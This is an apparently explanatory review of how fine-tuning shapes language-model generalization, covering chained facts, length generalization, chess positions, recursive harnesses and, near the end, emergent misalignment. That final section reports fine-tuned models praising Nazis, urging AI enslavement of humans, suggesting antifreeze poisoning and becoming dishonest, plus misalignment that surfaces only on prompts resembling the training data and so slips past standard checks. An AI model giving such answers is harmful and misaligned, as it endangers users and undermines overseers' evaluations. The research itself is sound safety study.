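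With λ at 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. The two Llama models gained less, from 8.9 to 10.6 percent and from 13.2 to 15.7 percent. All four still recalled about 98 percent of the single facts. The gains are probably real, since they appeared in every repeat of the experiment. But the models still got more than four fifths of the chained questions wrong.

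The location of the facts probably explains only part of the failure. Balesni and colleagues forced a Llama model to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, which is the right order for looking them up, but the model still did hardly better than chance. They suspect a mismatch, because the model learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to one question and to read "Hay" as the start of another, and its internal versions of the name may differ. The copying test suggests that such a mismatch doesn't always prevent the lookup, since many representations from late layers did work when copied into the middle layers.

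### The same facts in the prompt

Putting facts in the prompt avoids many of these failures. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the same documents in its prompt, then asked it the same questions.

The model correctly answered nearly all reversed questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments when the facts were in its prompt, but almost none after it was fine-tuned on them. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it chose names it had learned to give as answers in training, whatever the question was.

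The researchers also tested simple logic with made-up words. The model learned, for example, that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than guessing, but putting the statements in the prompt did much better. The gap was narrower in a larger set of documents describing 110 categories of animals and objects, again with made-up names. Fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because other statements supported the same conclusion. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has more than one reason to conclude that eagles are birds. When the documents said only what type of thing a category was, and the model had to infer everything else, neither method did well.

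Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from prompts to improve its fine-tuning data. They gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from one chosen document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests.

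For the bank, this would mean adding a sentence that says the office for deceased customers' accounts closes at 4 p.m. The remedy works, but someone or something has to draw the inference before training. A set of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 possible pairs, most of them useless, so the bank would have to guess which ones its customers will ask about. It could instead put the relevant facts in the prompt when a customer asks a question. The evidence comes from a single model, and the made-up words may have made both methods look worse than they would with ordinary words.

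### Inferring a fact that no example states

Other experiments seem to conflict with these results. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models can work out a fact that appears nowhere in their training data and then use it to answer new kinds of questions.

In the main example, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers about each coded city's distance and direction from other places. All the named cities used for comparison were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't infer the location from a neighbouring town. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances. In each prompt, they told the model that the codes stood for real cities, but not which ones.

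The model correctly named the city that a code stood for 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It also gave a 57 percent probability to the right local food from a list of five, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. It had to answer without writing any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on this and three other tasks, though the two models differ in more than size.

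Here, fine-tuning worked better than prompting. With up to 200 of the distance examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 couldn't identify the cities at all. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite, but on a different kind of task. Their questions mostly required a short logical step from one or two clear statements, which a model can take when the statements are in its prompt. Locating a city requires combining many imprecise measurements, and the model had to do this without writing out any calculations.

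Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names. The model could often write down a function's definition. It could even work backwards from an output to the input, although the input had always come first in training. The researchers argue that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because a simple function isn't an arbitrary link between two new names. Once the model has identified the function as "add 14", it can use what it learned about subtraction in pretraining.

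The city experiment and the failures with chained facts are compatible because training rewards different things in each. Once a model links City 50337 to Paris, its existing knowledge of geography helps it predict the distances to Sydney, Santiago and hundreds of other places, which lowers the loss on about 5,000 training examples. In the biomedical data, linking the embryo to Mecasermin would not lower the loss on any training question.

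The food question also combines a new fact with an old one, since the model already knew what people eat in France. Balesni and colleagues tested this by teaching Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asking questions such as who created a particular person's favourite language. Without writing out its reasoning, the model answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly, though it knew only about 65 percent of the older facts to begin with. When both facts were new, it did no better than chance unless they had appeared in the same training document. The bank's facts about Leeds are both new, so teaching them together would at least help.

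Relying on old knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to mistake it for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities to avoid this problem, so the 56 percent success rate probably overstates how well the method would work for a less famous city.

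## Longer problems and new combinations of known steps

Suppose the bank's model can work out the fee on one transfer and convert one amount from euros to pounds. A customer asks for the total cost of five transfers in three currencies. To answer, the model has to carry out more steps than any training example contained and combine them in a new way, but it needs no new facts, unlike in the question about the Leeds office.

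Length generalization is the ability to learn from short problems and solve longer ones of the same kind. Compositional generalization is the ability to solve an unseen problem by combining familiar ones. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) describes a family of such problems as a set of modules and a rule for combining them. For instance, the modules could be objects, and the rule could place several of them in one picture. With 20 objects and three per picture, there are 1,140 possible combinations, so a training set can include every object and still leave out most combinations.

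### How small errors add up

A model can know every step and still fail on a long problem. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all N steps right is

P(N steps right) = pᴺ

At 99 percent per step, a model gets through 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
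|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 90.4 | 36.6 | 0.004 |
| 99.9 percent | 99.0 | 90.5 | 36.8 |
| 99.99 percent | 99.9 | 99.0 | 90.5 |

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* fits this formula to the results of leading models on three kinds of puzzle. For tracking positions on a grid and following chains of aliases, p was above 0.92 for the strongest models. A per-step success rate of 0.92 would mean 66 percent success over five steps, but only 1.5 percent over 50. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* describes the formula as an approximation because it assumes that failures at different steps are independent.

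The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allow for recovery. Let ε be the chance that a model goes wrong at a step when everything so far is right, and c the chance that a step puts an earlier error right. The chance of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

and it approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues take c to be very small, since a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right answer by luck, and they conclude that models will rapidly fail as problems get longer. But c can be much larger for a model that checks its work. If ε is 1 percent and each step has a 10 percent chance of repairing an earlier error, the model is right about 91 percent of the time after 100 steps.

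A model that has learned the right method should get gradually worse as problems get longer, though checking its work can offset much of the decline. A model whose method works only on short problems should do well up to the lengths in its training data and then fail abruptly. The early fine-tuning experiments mostly found abrupt failure.

### Longer inputs

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used two simple tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and decides whether the number of ones is odd or even. Reading left to right and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even solves this for a string of any length. In the other task, the model reads a short program that sets variables to true or false, then gives the value of the last variable.

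Four of Google's LaMDA models, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on parity and program tasks. The parity strings had 10 to 21 digits in training and 3 to 40 in testing, while the programs had 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. The models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but much worse beyond them. The largest model did hardly any better than the smallest, despite having about 260 times as many parameters. Lack of capacity can't be the explanation, since the left-to-right method requires remembering only one bit.

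Another version of the parity task kept every string at 30 digits and varied the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100 percent in that range but did about as well as guessing outside it, so the length of the text wasn't the only problem. Anil and colleagues think the models counted all the ones at once and learned which totals were even. A model that does this can learn that 14 is even and 15 is odd without learning anything about 23.

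The researchers also trained models to write out the running result after each digit, which should have pushed them towards the left-to-right method. These models also failed on longer strings, and they made mistakes even in the early steps. They got the fifth step wrong more often in a long string than in a short one, although the step is the same in both. This contradicts the simple formula, in which the error rate per step doesn't depend on the length of the problem. Anil and colleagues conclude that the extra digits distracted the models from the one they needed to read. Padding short strings to the same length as long ones helped, but didn't solve the problem.

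Prompting worked much better. The researchers rewrote parity as a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and put a few short worked examples in the prompt of a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the model could follow the pattern for up to 20 people, with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning it with worked examples in each prompt improved its performance further, and its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step.

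The same training didn't help with longer programs. The untuned model was already good at the coin problem and poor at the programs, so Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning preserves length generalization only when the model already has the skill. They call for more rigorous tests of this idea, which fits the evidence from earlier sections that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

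### Long multiplication

Dziri and colleagues chose long multiplication because it combines a few simple operations. To work out 7 × 49, a person multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. Larger numbers need more of the same steps. In 2023, GPT-4 without fine-tuning got only 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

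The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering most of the possible questions up to three digits by three. It was nearly perfect on held-out questions of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same pattern appeared on logic puzzles and on a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and training on fully worked solutions didn't change it. The researchers also continued training on multiplication long after the model had stopped improving, to see whether it would suddenly learn the general method, an effect called grokking. One run made 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000, but accuracy on larger numbers didn't rise.

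The researchers propose two causes, one of which is that the models matched patterns instead of learning the method. The fine-tuned models learned shortcuts that give part of a product without the whole calculation. For instance, the last digit of 347 × 86 must be 2, because 7 × 6 is 42. The researchers also broke each solution into its parts and looked for those parts in the training data. The parts of correctly solved problems appeared there much more often than the parts of problems the models got wrong. This correlation suggests pattern matching but doesn't prove it, and the researchers had no access to the models' internals.

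The other proposed cause is that errors build up. In the written steps, the researchers found more steps that correctly processed a wrong earlier result than steps that were themselves wrong. Even among correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size the model hadn't trained on, 82.3 percent had at least one mistake in the working. The model may have memorized some of these products during pretraining.

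These results describe GPT-3 as fine-tuned in 2023 and don't set a limit for later models. A current model can also write code to do the multiplication. The user then gets the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model learned multiplication from its examples.

### Changing the training

Some later experiments got better results by changing how a network reads its input or which examples it learns from. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) revisited the parity task, with written steps, training models on 10 to 40 digits and testing them on up to 200. The models used Predictive Position Coupling, which gives the same position label to pieces of text that belong together, such as a digit and the step that processes it. Models that used alternatives to this technique did significantly worse on longer strings. Part of the difficulty with length therefore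 seems to be finding the right place in the text.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied the choice of training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that combine several basic operations. A handful of examples taught the models to form new combinations, provided the examples had no shortcuts. A three-step example has a shortcut, for instance, if a single step gives the same output. Ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Subsequent reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

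If this result holds more widely, it helps explain why 1.8 million multiplications weren't enough. Many of them let the model get part of the answer by a shortcut, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't have changed that.

### Altered arithmetic

A model may also have to use familiar steps under an unfamiliar rule. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) presents arithmetic problems with nine such rules. Under one, the plus sign might mean multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. Others reverse the digits of every number, add a constant to the result, or make the result negative.

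The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to work out the rule from eight examples in the prompt, using 2,500 such sets for each rule. They compared it with the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model in three experiments:

- **Training on all nine rules.** On new problems, accuracy rose by 55.1 percentage points for the rule that makes results negative. The gains for most other rules were much smaller than on the training problems, and accuracy fell by 21.4 points for a rule that swaps two digits.
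- **Training on one rule.** The model got worse at the other eight.
- **Training on eight rules.** On the rule left out, accuracy rose by 31.3 points if that was the negative rule. For other rules it barely rose or fell, with a drop of 25.5 points for swapping digits.

Only the simplest rule, the negative rule, carried over. It applies to the final result of any calculation, and a model can infer it from the minus signs in the examples. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model started from the base model, while the model it was compared with had been through general instruction training. Skipping that training may explain some of the losses, but this setup can't explain all of them, since it worked for the negative rule.

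Most models had more trouble finding a rule than applying one. With the rule stated in the prompt and no examples, Qwen2.5-72B got 81.7 percent of the problems right. With 512 examples and no stated rule, it got 51.3 percent. (GPT-5 did well both ways, with 83.7 and 87.7 percent.)

Much of the trouble came from meanings the model already knew. When the researchers used arbitrary letters for the operations, so that "5 A 4" might mean 5 + 4, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.3 percent with 512 examples. When they used the ordinary signs with swapped meanings, it scored 19.5 percent. The bank's model would have the same difficulty replacing the old notice period with the new one if it had to infer the change from recent letters.

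### Unfamiliar chess positions

In chess, the rules stay the same while the positions change. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested language models on three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The less familiar positions came from ten random moves by each side. The unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

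They measured each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which they also assigned to illegal moves. The table shows results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves (percent) | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves (percent) | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
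|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 14 | 2.2 | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 207 | 17.0 | 434 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6 | 729 | 72.0 | 830 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. When the pieces were placed randomly and the models didn't reason at length, each made illegal moves at least 70 percent of the time. Their legal moves in these positions were no better than random legal moves. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost only about a quarter as much as random ones.

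Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because a bishop moves the same way in every position. The quality of the moves is harder to interpret, because random positions may be harder to play well. The figures for Claude need some caution because the scoring program couldn't read 14.4 percent of Claude's answers as moves and counted them as illegal, which accounts for nearly half of its illegal moves. But Gemini had almost no unreadable answers, and the pattern also appeared when the researchers scored the moves in a different notation.

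With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that the loss fell by a smaller percentage in unfamiliar positions, although the model wrote about five times as much, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized. That seems too strong, because reasoning removed nearly two-thirds of the loss in positions the model had almost certainly never seen. The remaining loss is still about the value of a bishop on every move.

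The study shows that models from 2025 and early 2026 could apply rules well in common situations but break them in rare ones. It didn't fine-tune any model, so it doesn't show whether training on ordinary games or on random positions would have fixed this.

### Turning a long task into short ones

A developer can design a model's harness so that the model only sees short problems, instead of training it to handle longer ones. The harness is the program that controls what text the model reads at each step and which tools it can use. Many harnesses show the model everything it has done so far, so the text grows with the task and eventually looks unlike anything in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive language models, which open a fresh context for each subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer.

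Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model inside a harness of this kind. One task is to answer questions about a long list, such as how many entries belong to a certain category. The harness keeps the list outside the model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the list into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of the model for labelling, and adds up the labels. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call gets a piece of the usual size.

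The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters by RL on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When trained without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. With the harness, results on the long tasks rose along with those on the short ones. The method also carried over to new subjects. For example, training the model to find texts with a similar writing style made it better at finding similar mathematics problems.

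A harness that only let the model write code did well when a program could solve the whole task, but struggled when the task needed many separate judgements. The recursive harness could use the model for those judgements. This is good evidence that the model had learned a way to divide up work that doesn't depend on length. The pieces still had to be easy for the model, because training covered only the main model's decisions, not the labelling.

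The benefit was smaller on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share the structure of the training tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Set-up | Qwen3, 30 billion | Qwen3.8, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, RL on tasks made to resemble the benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
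| Harness, supervised fine-tuning on such tasks | – | 58.5 |

For the weaker model, RL on the short tasks only brought performance with the harness back to the level of the model without it. The stronger model gained much more from the harness than from this training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best result, but another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed the training tasks after being shown separate examples from each benchmark. The test content was new, but the training tasks had been designed with the kind of solution it needed in mind.

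Zhang and colleagues then tested combinations of whole tasks. They selected 87 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5 percent of the time and joined them in chains of four, where the model had to solve each task to see the next. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed about 90 percent of the chains, or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2 percent. The model worked through all four tasks in a single growing context, which made each one harder. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5 percent. Telling it to do this without the further training lowered its completion rate from 55.2 to 47.2 percent.

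Sometimes written advice is enough to improve a model's performance on longer problems. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems that require long chains of reasoning, though leading models can manage each step. At its release in 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 9.8 percent. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab used an easier set of 500 similar problems, on which the same model scored 38.7 percent. With a recursive harness it scored 50.6 percent, although it did much worse in mathematics and computer science, where it often ran out of time trying every possibility. They then had Claude Code read the failed attempts and write some advice, and the score rose to 65.6 percent.

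The model's parameters didn't change, so much of its original failure came from how it organized the work. Similar advice didn't help the model without the harness. The improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the advice came from attempts at the same problems the researchers used for the final score. The harness could also run code, which helps greatly with the chess and logic problems.

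### Frontier results in 2026

The strongest current systems solve problems that require long chains of correct steps. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

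These results show that some language models can combine many steps correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that fine-tuning on short problems teaches a model to solve long ones. The systems that produced them reason at length, and many also use tools, multiple agents or repeated attempts. As in the pass@k experiments, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate per attempt, provided a program can recognize a correct proof. Pretraining may also have supplied most of the methods these systems use.

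Recent models have done less well on some everyday research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Like the mathematical results, this is a test of complete systems, so it can't show whether the weakness comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or the way the models organized their work.

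To measure what fine-tuning adds, researchers would have to test the same model on long problems before and after training it on short ones, with the same tools, harness and number of attempts each time. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with their six tasks, but for the leading commercial systems, only the developers have the earlier versions needed for the comparison.

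## Which pattern a model picks when several fit the data

In most of the failures so far, a model extended its examples too little, learning only that a king counts as 10, or learning a fact in only one order. A model can also extend its examples a long way but follow a pattern the developer didn't intend, because several patterns fit the data. This is underspecification, the problem of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and it affects models that people use. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic, in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest.

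### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Betley and colleagues found the best-known case by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for simple code. Each request came with a program that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data pointed out the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise the Nazis and say that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior on unrelated subjects.

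The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because Betley and colleagues fixed the larger set in advance but picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

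Betley and colleagues trained three other models for comparison. One learned from the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another learned from insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class, and it showed almost no misalignment. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. According to Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, it behaved quite differently from the original insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones.

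The classroom version is the most informative because the model still learns to write insecure code. In the original data, "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit every answer. In the classroom version, the user asks for the flaws, so providing them is helpful and "harm the user" no longer fits. Changing a few words in the prompts therefore changed which pattern the model extended.

The variety of the training data also mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

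*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* interprets these results differently, arguing that the model loses the controls OpenAI had added and goes back to predicting text much as it did after pretraining, rather than becoming malicious. Two later findings count against this as a full explanation. Evans reports that base models, which never had such controls, also become misaligned when trained on insecure code. A 2026 study described below found that fine-tuned models usually differed from the base model in how harmful their answers were, and that their harmfulness was only weakly correlated with the base model's across questions.

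### Where the benign framing stops working

The classroom framing worked less well than it first seemed to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom data and found significant misalignment when the test questions resembled the training prompts, for instance by saying a task was for educational purposes.

They found the same with other remedies. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

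The harmless recipes ruled out the pattern "always give harmful advice", but two others still fit the data: "put poison in fish recipes" and "give harmful advice about anything to do with the sea". The model's answers went beyond recipes, so it had learned something closer to the second, broader pattern.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25 percent when they told the same models to write each answer inside a Python template, and it was still 22.3 percent for models trained on only 20 percent insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect.

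A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that all these models were safe. The remedies did reduce misalignment, but part of what they did was to confine it to prompts that look like the bad data. (Explaining the intended values to a model before fine-tuning is another way to steer its choice, which the next section covers.)

### Old names for birds

The broad pattern can also be harmless. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. According to *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, the model took on the character of someone living in the 19th century, and its answers changed on subjects unrelated to birds.

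The rules "use the old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the 19th century" produce the same training answers. The first is narrower, and most people would call it simpler. But a model pretrained on a lot of old text can presumably already write as people did then, so one general shift is enough to produce all the old names. The experiment illustrates the earlier point that there is no single measure of simplicity, since how simple a change is depends on what the model has already learned.

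OpenAI's researchers explain emergent misalignment in a similar way. According to Quanta Magazine, they think a model learns many types of personality in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice strengthens an immoral one. They also found that further fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow pattern

Evans gives a partial explanation of why the change spreads. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data by being malicious only about code, but every example shows bad behavior, so none trains it to stay helpful elsewhere.

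This explains why training can produce the broad pattern, but not why it tends to produce that pattern rather than a narrow one. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues (2026) took this as a sign that researchers poorly understand why models learn one pattern rather than another. They investigated whether a narrow solution exists and, if so, why models don't learn it.

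One experiment used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't teach the model to give bad advice only on medical questions. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. With 12 good examples for every bad one, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

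What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives each possible next token t a probability p(t), and the fine-tuned model gives it q(t), one form of the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

It is zero when the two models agree on every token. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the original model gives them 90 and 10 percent. If the fine-tuned model gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is 0.37. If it reverses the original probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. Soligo and colleagues added this to the ordinary loss:

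L = loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL on other subjects

When the penalty's weight λ was high enough, the model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the model could represent the narrow pattern, but ordinary training didn't lead to it.

The researchers then compared narrow and broad solutions of the same form. Some were LoRA adapters, and others were a single list of numbers added to the model's internal values at one layer. They compared them in three ways:

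1. They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and did so with a smaller change.
2. They disturbed each solution by replacing x, the learned numbers, with √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80 percent of x. For any amount of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
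3. They removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model drifted to the broad one and became generally misaligned.

A generally malicious model predicts bad medical advice better than one that specializes in it, which seems odd. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. It may assign only a 95 percent probability that a question about a sore jaw is medical, and any uncertainty lowers the probability it gives to the bad answer. The broad model gives bad advice in either case. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation properly.

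The first two comparisons are less conclusive than they look, because the narrow solutions were trained to meet a second requirement and so probably fit the medical examples somewhat less well. The drift is better evidence, because it occurs when a model that starts from the narrow solution is trained on the ordinary objective. It shows that ordinary training leads these models to the broad solution, but it doesn't explain why pretraining ties bad medical advice so closely to other kinds of harm.

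### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues use "fine-tuning spillover" to mean any unplanned change that fine-tuning on a few examples causes elsewhere. They prove that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions.

For example, a model with two parameters might output θ₁a + θ₂b for an input (a, b). If fine-tuning has to raise the output for (1, 1) by 2, training makes the smallest parameter change that works, which is to add 1 to each. The output for (1, −1) stays the same, but the output for (1, 0) rises by 1, and the output for (10, 0), the furthest of these inputs from the training example, rises by 10.

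For a model f, the researchers define spillover as half the average squared change in its output over some other set of inputs x:

Spill = ½ · E[ ‖f_after(x) − f_before(x)‖² ]

Their theorem gives a minimum for it:

Spill ≥ c · ( γ · ‖r₀‖ / (α · σ) )²

Here ‖r₀‖ is the total size of the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, so it measures how much training has to change. σ is the greatest sensitivity of the outputs on those examples to a change in the parameters, α is a scaling factor that can be set to 1, and c is a constant. The important quantity is γ, the overlap. Fitting the examples moves the parameters in certain directions, and a step of length 1 in any of those directions has an average squared effect of at least γ² on the other inputs. If every direction that fits the examples also affects the other inputs, then fitting the examples must change the answers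 to those inputs.

In the two-parameter model, suppose the other inputs are all (1, 0). Then γ² is ½, ‖r₀‖ is 2 and σ is √2, so the squared term is 1. The output rises by 1, so the actual spillover is ½.

The bound doesn't depend on the model's total number of parameters, so spare capacity alone doesn't prevent spillover. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values doesn't necessarily help either. In tests on a small network with one attention layer, a penalty on parameter changes made those changes smaller, but large overlaps still produced large spillover. This may be why Soligo and colleagues needed a penalty on the model's answers.

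The theorem leaves much of emergent misalignment unexplained. It covers only squared error and small parameter changes, and it gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the direction that affects the other inputs least. For 6,000 programs of many tokens each, the guaranteed minimum change could be close to zero. The theorem also guarantees only that answers change, not that they become malicious or Victorian. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on small models and say that real language models need a more detailed study.

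### Training, starting model and data

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of emergent misalignment in the course of training, the model before fine-tuning, and the relation between training prompts and test questions. They studied language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more misaligned it usually became. To test whether some training runs would find a narrower solution on their own, researchers trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also gave better-behaved answers. On the larger sets of questions, the lower-loss run in such a pair scored at most about 4 points better on a 100-point scale. This fits the finding that models tend to learn the broad solution,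 though it comes from one model and one dataset.

The model's state before fine-tuning partly determined which questions it would later answer harmfully. The researchers could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful the later answers were from the model's internal values for each question, recorded before fine-tuning. They fitted the predictor to scores from models that had already been through the fine-tuning, so this isn't yet a forecast for a new dataset.

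Fine-tuning also moved the internal values for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. The more a question's values had overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they moved. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions accounted for 3 percent. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26 percent. This overlap resembles the one in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem, but it concerns internal values rather than parameters.

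Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Models trained on the most downvoted answers became broadly misaligned. Surprisingly, so did models trained on the most upvoted answers, though to a lesser degree. This means bad intent in the answers can't be the only cause. Some of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training. If so, these results fit the rival reading better than the code experiments do.

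Researchers disagree about when misalignment emerges during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at regular intervals while training them on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version without significant misalignment had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. They conclude that stopping training early usually prevents misalignment. Evans, however, reports that models trained on insecure and secure code differed very early in training, and that misalignment and insecure code then increased gradually together.

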